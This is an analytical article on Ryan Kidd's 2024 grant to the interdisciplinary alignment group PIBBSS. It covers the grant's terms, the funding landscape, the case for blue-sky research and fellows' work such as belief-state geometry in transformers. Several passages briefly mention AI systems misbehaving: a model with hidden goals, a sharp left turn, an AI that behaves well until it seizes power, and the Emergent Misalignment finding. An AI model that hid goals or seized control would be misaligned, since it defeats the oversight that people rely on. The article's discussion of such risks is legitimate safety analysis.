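# Ryan Kidd's case for funding PIBBSS and interdisciplinary alignment research

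## What did Ryan Kidd fund, and on what terms?

In September 2024 Ryan Kidd, then co-director of the AI safety training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a small organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI alignment. Kidd published his reasons for the gift and several doubts about it, and PIBBSS's leaders, some of its mentors and some outsiders replied. They disagree about how much of a young field's money should go to basic research, and to what kind.

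AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when it has become more capable than the people supervising it. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it scores well, but a good score doesn't show what aims the system has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, meant to apply to AI systems of any design. Kidd counts both as basic research, although only mechanistic interpretability needs an existing model to study.

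### PIBBSS in 2024

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. They reasoned that several sciences already study intelligent behaviour in brains, evolving populations and human institutions, and that people trained in those sciences might see things about AI that computer scientists miss. PIBBSS's main programme is a summer fellowship of about three months, in which each fellow works full time with an AI safety mentor on a project that joins their two fields. According to its call for second-year applicants, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, the first cohort had 20 fellows, from fields as far apart as computational neuroscience and the humanities. They shared an office and went on research retreats in Oxford and Prague.

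In January 2024 PIBBSS announced a trial of a longer programme, the affiliateship, which pays a researcher to work in-house for six months or more with a research manager and engineering help. PIBBSS describes the fellowship as a way to widen the pool of people in the field, and the affiliateship as a way to widen the range of technical research. By about the start of 2025 it had put some 50 researchers through the fellowship, was supporting six affiliates, and had run more than 15 workshops, retreats and similar events. It aimed at people later in their careers than most training programmes do, from those midway through a doctorate to professors.

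Kidd's gift arrived less than three months after PIBBSS changed its leadership. On 1 July 2024, Nora Ammann announced in *New executive team and board PIBBSS* that she was stepping down as director to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić took over jointly. Teixeira, who had joined a little over eight months earlier to manage the affiliates' research, took charge of all research. Nešić continued to run operations, as he had for about two years. Ammann moved to a new board, which also included Gabriel Weil, a law professor and former fellow.

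The team that would spend the money differed somewhat from the team whose record had earned it, and Kidd was open about this. Kidd wrote that they did not know Teixeira very well, respected Nešić a lot, and had "highly endorsed" Ammann's vision for PIBBSS while wanting a different one for MATS.

The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and only the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. It has also grown, and for 2026 it advertised a summer fellowship in London and two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics at the Fields Institute in Toronto. A first winter cohort of about 20 was due to start in Cape Town in November 2026, and PIBBSS counted more than 73 fellowship alumni by then.

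### MATS and the person giving the money

Kidd came to AI safety from physics, with a doctorate from the University of Queensland. Kidd was co-executive director of MATS from 2022 to 2026 and is now its chief executive. MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars in 2024 and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. It gives promising researchers an established mentor, an office, a stipend and a community for a few months. When Kidd made the grant, the programme lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, it now lasts twelve weeks, and 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021.

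Kidd was an unusual donor to PIBBSS because they ran MATS, the larger neighbouring programme, and thought its mix of research was the better overall strategy for making AI safe. They supported PIBBSS as a complement, to do work that MATS and the AI companies were leaving undone and to train "Connectors" between theory and experiment, which MATS was badly set up to do. Kidd declared no conflict of interest. The two programmes did overlap slightly, as Adam Shai, a PIBBSS affiliate, was due to take on scholars in the next round of MATS.

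### How regranting works

Kidd gave the $25,000 as a regrantor on Manifund, a charitable funding website. The money was neither his own nor MATS's. A regrantor chooses grants using a budget from a donor who trusts their judgement. Manifund opened its programme with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each and about $2 million in total.

A donor pays money into the charity behind the site and divides it among regrantors. Each regrantor looks for projects, usually through people they know, or picks from the appeals that organisations post on the site. PIBBSS had posted such an appeal. The regrantor decides alone and writes an explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, and then release the money. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but promises to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". It publishes the names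 of both parties, the amount and the explanation, so outsiders can follow Kidd's giving in some detail.

Kidd has been a regrantor on Manifund since 2023. Their budget was $50,000 at first and $250,000 in 2024, a tenth of which went to PIBBSS. The grant was fairly large for Manifund, whose regrantors had made 331 grants by the middle of 2026, totaling $5.1 million, or roughly $15,000 each on average.

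### The terms of the grant

PIBBSS had set $25,000 as the minimum its appeal had to raise for the project to go ahead. Kidd donated exactly that amount, saying it would give other donors time to consider the project's merits and perhaps contribute. The gift was partly a way to keep the appeal open until someone better placed could judge it.

Kidd handled other grants of the same period differently. When a colleague proposed a weekend course for Australian engineers who wanted to move into AI safety, Kidd covered the entire cost of $14,901 because they believed they knew the Australian talent pool better than other funders did. But Kidd wrote of the speculative basic research that PIBBSS supports, "I don't really know how to evaluate such research myself." They preferred to leave the evaluation to experts, and named PIBBSS as an organisation that could supply the expertise.

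This left nobody outside PIBBSS who had closely examined the research plans. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, praised the write-up and said that he was "generally deferring to regrantor Ryan Kidd". Kidd in turn was deferring to PIBBSS. This was not improper, since regranting exists to let donors rely on someone else's judgement, and Kidd knew first-hand some of the people and what earlier fellows had produced. But the grant is weak evidence about the quality of the research PIBBSS was planning, though it is better evidence that a well-informed person working in a nearby part of the field saw a gap and trusted these people to fill it.

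Kidd attached no conditions and, in their explanation, did not assign the money to a particular programme. But they did ask PIBBSS not to drift from unusual ideas towards mainstream interpretability, and to publish how it chooses applicants and research priorities so that others could comment.

Funders in this field call a grant "counterfactual" if it brings about something that would not have happened without it. Kidd judged this grant "not very counterfactual" because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a track record, so it could probably find the money elsewhere. Kidd still thought the grant was meaningful because the big AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability.

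Kidd had made a more counterfactual grant in 2023, when they gave $20,000 to the founders of Timaeus, a new group studying how neural networks develop during training. The founders had said they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. Kidd's grant was part of the $143,000 from four regrantors that got the group started. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* ranks funding Timaeus first among the programme's successes, because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that went on to win a $160 million grant. Manifund was raising money when it wrote that, and one success picked out afterwards doesn't show how well the average grant did. Still, $20,000 can decide whether a new group hires someone, but an extra $25,000 is much less likely to change what an organisation does once it has a staff, a board and three cohorts of fellows.

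### What $25,000 buys

PIBBSS has published prices that can be used to gauge the size of Kidd's gift. They date from about January 2025 and come from a version of its Manifund appeal that PIBBSS rewrote after his grant, so what he saw in September 2024 may have been somewhat different. PIBBSS warns that the prices are approximate and may be too high, because some costs fall as a programme grows.

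An extra fellow cost about $30,000 for three months, and an extra affiliate about $50,000 for six months. Kidd's $25,000 would cover most of the cost of one fellow, or three months of one affiliate. It was more likely to go toward a fellow, because PIBBSS said that, as of January 2025, it would spend small gifts with no stated purpose on extra fellows before extra affiliates.

The appeal also set out three budgets for the whole organisation:

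| Budget | Period | Full-time technical staff | Fellows | Kidd's gift as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million ("bare bones") | 12 months | 4 | 10 | 2.1% |
| $3 million (main request) | 18 months | 7 | 20 | 0.8% |
| $5.1 million (upper) | 24 months | 8 | 20 in each of two years | 0.5% |

Even the smallest of these budgets comes to $100,000 a month, so the gift would last about a week. PIBBSS also says that $20,000 buys "a month of runway", but does not explain how this is consistent with a minimum budget five times as high. Presumably it means keeping the organisation open with most of its programmes stopped.

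Kidd could have compared these costs with those of MATS. In spring 2024, MATS estimated that one more scholar would cost $24,400, almost exactly what PIBBSS received a few months later. A PIBBSS fellow costs more but stays longer, so the weekly costs are close, at roughly $2,400 for MATS and $2,300 for PIBBSS. The estimates may not cover the same things, but on these numbers cost gives a donor little reason to prefer either programme, and the choice depends on what the extra researcher is likely to do.

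### Did a larger gift follow?

Kidd wrote that they might give PIBBSS "significantly more" later if they could not find better grants or if PIBBSS failed to raise money elsewhere.

The public donation record, which runs to about early November 2026, shows no second gift to PIBBSS. After the PIBBSS grant, Kidd made 63 further donations through Manifund, worth about $336,000. They funded travel grants, safety tests for AI models, documentaries, policy research and a musical about AI safety, among other things. None was above $20,000, and most were $5,000 or less. The record doesn't name the recipient of one $10,000 donation from about July 2026, so PIBBSS could conceivably have received that amount, but no more than that. The $25,000 PIBBSS grant remains Kidd's second-largest single grant on the site, after $39,000 for an AI safety textbook.

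Kidd had the money to give more. Manifund deposited about $245,000 more in their account over the same period, and about $65,000 was still there at the end. The lack of a further grant doesn't mean Kidd had lost faith in PIBBSS, either. They had said only that they might give more if one of two things happened. The simplest reading is that neither did, because Kidd kept finding other projects they liked and PIBBSS continued to find other donors.

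One of those donors was another regrantor, Gavin Leech, who gave PIBBSS $25,000 in December 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists grants from April 2025 to June 2026, includes that grant but none from Kidd to PIBBSS. Leech, who had once volunteered on the fellowship's admissions team, wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety had quite often come in through PIBBSS. Leech was also less comfortable with its finances than Kidd had been the year before. As far as Leech knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year's money in hand, even though its strategy depends on waiting a long time for a few big successes.

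## Why pay for research that may never be needed?

Waiting years for a few big successes makes sense only if they would matter a great deal. Kidd argued that they might in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a forum post that repeats the explanation on Manifund with small changes. PIBBSS mainly supports "blue sky" research, meaning basic research with a low chance of success and no short-term application in view. Kidd thinks such research could become critical if AI is harder to align than they expect.

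### What everyone else is doing

Kidd counts about half of the technical research at MATS as basic, including interpretability, agent foundations and "evals" (tests of what a model can do). The other half is applied, such as methods for overseeing AI systems and limiting the damage a misbehaving one could do. Kidd thinks this is the better mix overall. But when Kidd also counts the safety research done at AI companies, the more likely futures look fairly well covered and speculative basic research looks neglected. So Kidd can prefer MATS's strategy and still think PIBBSS is a good use of additional funding.

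The argument resembles the case for diversifying investments. An extra researcher usually adds less to a crowded problem than to a neglected one, and if the popular methods all rest on the same false assumption, they will all fail. In an interview around the start of 2026, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund and complained that the field tends to crowd into whichever approach looks best. But Kidd didn't want everyone chasing new ideas, and said that a strong experimenter who dropped their work to look for a new paradigm would be doing harm, because the central approaches were "still our actual best bets".

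Neglect alone is a poor reason to fund research, since people also neglect hopeless research. Kidd also has to identify plausible futures in which the work would matter, and Kidd names four.

### When blue-sky research might matter

The research could be needed if, for example, "alignment MVPs" don't work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, coined the term from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing. An alignment MVP is an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to take over alignment research from people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the field's money and people are behind this plan. Its critics say that any AI good enough to do the research would already be dangerous. Kidd answers that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is useful without being dangerous, at least for writing software.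 He accepts that this won't persuade people who think alignment needs much better research judgement than AI systems have. If they are right, people will have to work out the theory themselves, and it would help to have started early.

Kidd also worries about a "sharp left turn", a hypothesised point at which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise but its alignment does not. Kidd describes current models as messy collections of rules of thumb, triggered by different contexts. A later model might come to pursue consistent long-term goals, and methods tested only on models like today's could then stop working. A theory that covers agents of any design might still apply.

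In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems design better AI systems, which then make further improvements faster. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Kidd thinks the transition could take six months or less if better algorithms are enough, or a decade if it requires far more computing hardware. In a fast takeoff, developers have little time to notice and fix mistakes, so their methods may have to work the first time.

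The remaining scenario is that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, takes longer to arrive than Kidd expects. He includes it in the forum post but not in the Manifund comment. It is an odd "worst case" scenario, because more time is mostly good news, but it probably suits blue-sky research best, since such research takes years. In early 2026 Kidd's middle estimate for AGI was about 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028, both taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. If an intelligence explosion happened in 2028, a deep theory of AI would be extremely valuable, but researchers would have almost no time to find one.

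Kidd is paying for this work as insurance, but PIBBSS considers it the main plan and doesn't see the harder futures as unlikely. In its appeal, PIBBSS gives "significant credence" to superintelligent AI within about 3 to 15 years and to fairly sharp left turns. It also takes seriously a smoother course, in which people gradually hand over more decisions to AI, and argues that a mature science of AI would help either way.

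### Who else pays for it

Kidd also thought the large funders of technical AI safety had moved towards applied research, or towards evals, which are useful for regulation. Manifund's regrantors could support more speculative work.

Kidd had little basis for leaving the choice of that work to PIBBSS. Kidd credited Ammann, who had just stepped down, with "quite deep models" of the subject, and got a similar impression from talking to Nešić. They still hoped to talk to Teixeira, the new head of research, and they hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that PIBBSS should explain its choices publicly but didn't think it was doing this very well. PIBBSS may well be the right judge of which theoretical projects are better than others, but it is badly placed to tell a donor whether to fund theoretical projects at all, because it needs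 donors to fund them.

Other funders' decisions offer a partial check. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field and now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in 2023. Austin Chen of Manifund found another $186,000 that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn. In April 2025, seven months after Kidd's gift, Open Philanthropy recommended three more grants totalling $1,686,290, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. That is 67 times what Kidd gave, and it supports his guess that PIBBSS could find money elsewhere. It doesn't quite refute his claim about the large funders, because Open Philanthropy paid from its budget for bringing people into the field, and a funder could lose interest in theoretical research and still like PIBBSS as a training programme.

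The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, against $289,000 for MATS. But all except $20,000 of the PIBBSS money was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups, and one group of three people accounted for $1,002,000 of the recommendation. The other nine added $12,000 between them. They may have recommended so little because their colleagues were already funding PIBBSS, so this isn't necessarily a rejection. Still, the recommendation looks more like strong support from a few people than agreement among experts.

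In the same 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only about $1.4 million, roughly 4% of its $34.3 million total, for theoretical work by five agent foundations groups and researchers.

Far more money is available now. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026, though it doesn't separate theoretical from applied work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and its partners have raised £27 million for alignment research. It funded 60 of the more than 800 applications in its first round, so many researchers were still looking for funding.

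The biggest change is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus joined. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the rest depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The money is for alignment theory and experiments in which AI does part of the work. Resolution can pass only a small part of it on to others, so it won't do much for a biologist with an untested idea. But it is now hard to say that large funders are avoiding theory. Kidd seems to have noticed the change, and by early 2026 he was praising Coefficient Giving for backing new research bets, including PIBBSS.

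### Would anyone use the results?

James Lucassen, who works on alignment, replied to Kidd's post with an objection that more money can't fix. Lucassen thinks alignment is much easier if takeoff is slow, and that all the prominent approaches rely heavily on a slow takeoff. Nobody knows whether it will be slow, and people have mostly given up trying to find out. Even if agent foundations researchers do good work for a fast takeoff, Lucassen expects AI companies to go ahead with the easier methods instead of using that work. Those methods are probably good enough if takeoff is slow, but if it is fast, Lucassen writes, "we die".

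Lucassen allowed two exceptions. Someone might find a way to detect a fast takeoff early, with evidence strong enough to make the leading companies pause or abandon their plans. Or agent foundations might produce a method so good that companies would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. Lucassen thought both were "pretty unlikely" but didn't conclude that the work was worthless, since extra effort on an unlikely project can still be very valuable.

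Kidd replied that takeoff speed mattered less to their decision than the time left before AGI or the risk of a sharp left turn. If takeoff were fast, they were "honestly not sure what research is most effective". This weakens Kidd's original case a little, because an intelligence explosion was one of the reasons they had given for blue-sky research. Kidd then described two worlds in which agent foundations seemed most useful:

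- Progress towards AGI stalls for a long time (an "AGI winter"), and researchers use the time to design highly reliable agents.
- Developers build alignment MVPs, governments or companies agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and the AIs quickly work out how to align it. Existing theory gives the AIs something to build on and helps people evaluate what they produce.

No AGI winter has come. The moratorium scenario is more interesting because it reverses Kidd's first argument, which treated blue-sky research as insurance in case alignment MVPs failed. In this scenario, the research is valuable because the MVPs succeed. Kidd has since moved further in this direction. They told The Cognitive Revolution that they had become more confident of getting useful work out of AI systems before obvious signs of danger appeared, but were just as afraid of hidden goals. They also thought AI might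 compress decades of alignment research into a short period, and that people could prepare for this by improving their understanding now.

Lucassen still saw a problem with the AGI winter, but conceded that having people oversee alignment work done by AI was probably the most persuasive argument for agent foundations they knew. They maintained that weak AGI can't solve alignment for us if takeoff is fast. The moratorium is meant to prevent a fast takeoff, so Kidd's scenario depends on a political agreement as well as on good research. Kidd is "very skeptical" that the world would ever shut down AI development altogether. A pause before superintelligence would be less drastic, but it would still require rival companies and countries to cooperate.

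Von Stengel argued that basic research into agency, minds and learning would be valuable in many scenarios, not only unusual ones, and would very likely inform ordinary work on AI systems in the near future. If so, companies would have a reason to use it whatever they believed about takeoff. They would also have more reason to pay for it themselves, which would make it less neglected. But basic science is often a poor investment for a single company because its competitors can use the results too.

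A small calculation shows how much the expected value of research depends on whether anyone uses it. For each future, that value is the chance of the future, times the chance that people use the research in it, times the benefit if they do. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from anyone involved. The benefits are averages that include failed projects, and they are lower in the ordinary future because many people are already working on it.

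| Extra research | Chance of that future | Chance of use | Benefit if used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-sky, hard future, developers willing to use it | 20% | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| Blue-sky, hard future, Lucassen's objection holds | 20% | 5% | 100 | 1 |
| Blue-sky, ordinary future, as von Stengel expects | 80% | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| Applied, ordinary future | 80% | 90% | 5 | 3.6 |

Counting only the hard future, blue-sky research is worth nearly three times as much as applied research if developers are willing to use it, but less than a third as much if Lucassen is right. The two are worth the same when there is an 18% chance that developers would use blue-sky research in that future. Von Stengel's view adds 2 to the blue-sky total, which almost makes up the difference even if Lucassen is right. The case is easier to make for anyone who thinks the hard future is much more likely than 20%,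 as PIBBSS seems to.

### Can AI do alignment research?

Kidd's moratorium scenario requires AI systems that can do alignment research and people who can judge that research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and that such supervision may not always work. That assumption fits agent foundations poorly, because the field has few experiments to check an answer against.

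Resolution is more optimistic about theory. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it argues that the best AI systems can now make real theoretical progress, and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that only raise a score. For instance, a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but this only shows that the theorem follows from its definitions. Someone still has to decide whether those definitions capture what we mean by an agent, or by a safe one. If AI does most of the proving, the best reason to pay people for blue-sky research now may be to get the definitions right.

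## Why recruit from other sciences, and what has come of it?

Getting the definitions right is hard because the agents in question are AI systems more capable than any yet built, so nobody can experiment on them. PIBBSS proposes to study stand-ins that may share some features with more advanced AI, such as brains, ant colonies, markets and today's AI models.

Ammann contrasts this with two more common approaches. Most AI safety researchers experiment on current models and hope the results will carry over to later ones. This gives them plenty of data, though perhaps about the wrong kind of system. Agent foundations researchers study what an idealised reasoner would do, and they have very little data. Natural systems provide data on kinds of intelligence that no AI developer has built.

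An AI may not resemble an ant colony in the ways that matter. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, Ammann said one should be suspicious of any single proxy, but more confident about whatever holds across several. This is sensible as long as the proxies are different enough. Brains, ant colonies and human societies all come from evolution, so a trait they share might be due to evolution and tell us little about a trained neural network.

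### The people MATS doesn't train

Kidd's argument is narrower and doesn't depend on any of this. It concerns the Connectors whom Kidd hoped PIBBSS would train. The term comes from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum username). Kidd managed and edited it. It draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, funders and other leading figures in AI safety, and sorts people into three types:

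- **Connectors** link theory to experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are examples.
- **Iterators** are strong experimenters who make fast progress on an existing line of research, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators, because they make everyone else more productive.

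Few organisations wanted to hire Connectors. AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted Iterators to clear it, while organisations of 10 to 30 people most needed Amplifiers. Small organisations usually already had a Connector in their founder and wanted people to work on the founder's ideas. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, said the ideas "would have to be really good". MATS and similar programmes were, if anything, getting too many applications from inexperienced would-be Connectors.

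Kidd agrees that there is little demand for Connectors, which could be a reason not to train more, but thinks the few who succeed can shape the whole field, often by building organisations around their ideas. One reader of the report commented that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The interviews couldn't measure demand from organisations that nobody had founded yet.

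In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd explains why MATS produces so few Connectors. The ten-week MATS programme is far shorter than the 12 to 24 months Kidd considers ideal. MATS chooses scholars to suit established mentors and gives less weight to whether they have original ideas. Its curriculum mostly covers scientific and engineering skills, with little time for generating research ideas or spotting gaps in the field.

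But the three-month PIBBSS fellowship is shorter than MATS with its extension. Most fellows also have a mentor, and by 2026 PIBBSS was telling applicants they didn't need a specific project in mind. The affiliateship fits Kidd's argument better, but it lasts six months, half of Kidd's minimum, so PIBBSS would have to keep people on for at least a second term. PIBBSS still differs from MATS in whom it selects. A physicist or law professor may arrive with ten years of theory that nobody has yet applied to AI.

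Even this advantage is uncertain. According to yams and colleagues, hiring a ready-made AI safety Connector from outside the field is nearly impossible, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is spending a lot of time doing it. Three months may be enough to find out whether a biologist has a useful idea, but probably not to turn the biologist into a Connector.

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. This forecast lends some support to Kidd's argument, but nobody has yet hired based on it. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

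According to the same interviews, the field's main bottleneck was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. PIBBSS's more experienced recruits should help, although a senior neuroscientist can't necessarily supervise AI safety research. Employers also complained that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently, and this applies to PIBBSS as much as to MATS.

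### Adam Shai and computational mechanics

Kidd also pointed to three academics whom PIBBSS had helped bring their skills to AI safety. The best known is Adam Shai, who spent more than a decade in neuroscience and, as a postdoc, recorded the brain activity of rats as they performed tasks. Shai told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that he was stunned by ChatGPT, and then shocked by how little its design explained its abilities. He joined Paul Riechers, a physicist who studied the limits of prediction, and they applied computational mechanics, a theory first developed for chaotic systems, to AI. The theory describes what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

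Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. You know the cycle but start watching at an unknown point. If you see a 1, it was probably the fixed 1, but there is a one-in-three chance that it was the random digit. If you then see another 1, you know exactly where you are in the cycle, because two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, and the next digit has to be 0.

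| Digits seen so far | Chance the next step is the fixed 0 | Chance it is the fixed 1 | Chance it is the random digit | Chance of seeing a 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three middle columns make up a "belief state", a set of probabilities for where the machine is in its cycle. The last two rows give the same odds for the next digit but have different belief states. After 0, 1 you can be sure the digit after next will be a 0, while after 1, 0 you can't. So a perfect predictor must track more than the odds for the next digit.

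Bayes's theorem gives the rule for updating a belief state η when a new symbol x appears:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the machine prints x and moves from one hidden state to another. The bold **1** is a column of ones that adds up the results so the new probabilities sum to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, keeps track of belief states. The test used a messier machine, with three hidden states, that prints the letters A, B and C. A belief state for this machine is three probabilities that sum to 1, so you can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner means certainty about one hidden state. The theory predicts that these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at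 smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden states. At each position, the network stores its intermediate results as a list of 64 numbers, the "residual stream", which each layer reads and adds to. They recorded these numbers after the last layer for every possible input, and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the three correct probabilities. When they plotted the results in the triangle, the predicted fractal appeared.

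Sixty-four numbers give a regression a lot of freedom, so they also checked that they hadn't forced the pattern onto the data. The pattern was absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point collapsed to the middle of the triangle. I think this is convincing evidence that the network contains the belief states, though it doesn't establish that the network uses them. Shai also acknowledged, in a post on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, that they had only tried very small examples.

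Later work has made progress on both problems. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that transformers carry out a partial version of Bayes's rule that handles many positions in parallel. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained a transformer on five independent hidden processes at once. The network used about 10 dimensions, enough to track each process separately, whereas tracking every combination of states would have taken 242.

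The best evidence that transformers use belief states came in November 2026, from a group that includes Fernando Rosas, a 2024 PIBBSS affiliate. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and found a separate belief state for each agent. When they replaced one of these with the belief state from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief state implied. The replacement didn't work for every process they tried.

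All these experiments used artificial data, and ordinary language has no known list of hidden states to check against. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for the same kind of triangle in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Simplex, the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, supported the work. Levinson found 13 groups of internal features that looked promising. In five of them, a point's position in the triangle predicted the next word better than any single feature did, on at least one of two tests. None of the three randomly assembled comparison groups passed either test.

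Levinson also tried to steer the model's writing by moving it around the triangle. The group that steered best, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. But the best-steering group had passed only the less informative of the two prediction tests. Levinson calls all this preliminary, which seems right.

Shai is close to an ideal Connector, having come from another science, used a theory to make a surprising prediction, confirmed it by experiment and built an organisation around the result. Shai and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2024. None of the work has yet detected a dangerous goal hidden in a model, so its value for safety is still unproven.

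It's less clear how much credit PIBBSS should get. Shai began the project on a grant from Lightspeed Grants, and the results were public by April 2024, only about three months after PIBBSS launched its affiliateship, so the ideas must have been fairly mature when Shai arrived. PIBBSS says it greatly improved the experimental side of the work by supplying engineering help, and Teixeira is a co-author of the paper. But MATS also lists the paper as the work of one of its fellows, because Riechers was a MATS scholar for part of the project. Piotrowski and colleagues thank both programmes in the 2025 sequel. Kidd thought MATS was bad at training Connectors, but it now has two of them, Shai and Riechers, as mentors.

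### Martín Soto and updateless decisions

Martín Soto, a 2023 fellow, worked on decision theory. An agent ordinarily chooses the best action given the facts it has learned. An updateless agent instead follows the plan it would have chosen before learning them.

Suppose someone who can reliably predict your behaviour flips a fair coin. On tails, they ask you for $100. On heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100. An updateless agent still pays, but an ordinary agent refuses and so never gets the $10,000 on heads either.

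The problem is harder if the coin flip is replaced by a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent could work out the answer by thinking longer, and it has to think to make good decisions at all. "Logical" updatelessness requires it to use some of its conclusions and ignore others, and it isn't obvious which ones to ignore.

Soto looked for an algorithm that could do this. In *Retrospective*, their account of the 2023 fellowship, Ammann and Nešić report that the algorithm had many of the properties Soto wanted but lacked some important ones. They don't say which properties it had or lacked, but they do say that Soto worked out which of them conflict with each other. This may be the more lasting result, since it saves others from looking for an algorithm that can't exist.

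Abram Demski, a longtime alignment researcher who mentored Soto, gave a 20% chance that Soto would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment". This is very high praise for Soto, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm is useful. By 2025 Soto was also doing experimental work and had co-authored *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In this case, PIBBSS may have helped the field gain a good researcher but not a new line of research.

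### Gabriel Weil and liability for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who later joined PIBBSS's board, began *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* as a fellow in 2023. The paper is about making AI companies pay for the risks they impose on everyone else.

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. This gives it a reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to require. But strict liability fails for the worst accidents. No company or insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be no courts left to hear the case.

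Weil's solution is to charge for these uninsurable risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Say that releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. If there is also a 10% chance that the system causes a smaller accident of a related kind, a court would have to add $10 billion in that case for the company to face the full expected cost. (The numbers are mine and only illustrate the principle.)

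The scheme depends on smaller accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. If an AI system behaves perfectly until it seizes power, there is nothing to sue over before then. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the company would need enough money or insurance to pay.

PIBBSS points to favourable reviews of Weil's paper from the AI safety community and coverage in Vox. That is a good reception for an academic paper, but its proposal can't make companies more careful unless judges or legislators adopt it. Weil is still a strong example for Kidd's argument, because few people already working on AI safety could have written the paper.

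### How have the other fellows done?

Kidd's three examples all support the case for recruiting outsiders, but none fits PIBBSS's original thesis very well, because none of the three researchers treated a brain or a society as a stand-in for future AI. Shai came from neuroscience but experimented on transformers, using a theory from physics. Soto studied idealised agents, and Weil studied incentives for companies.

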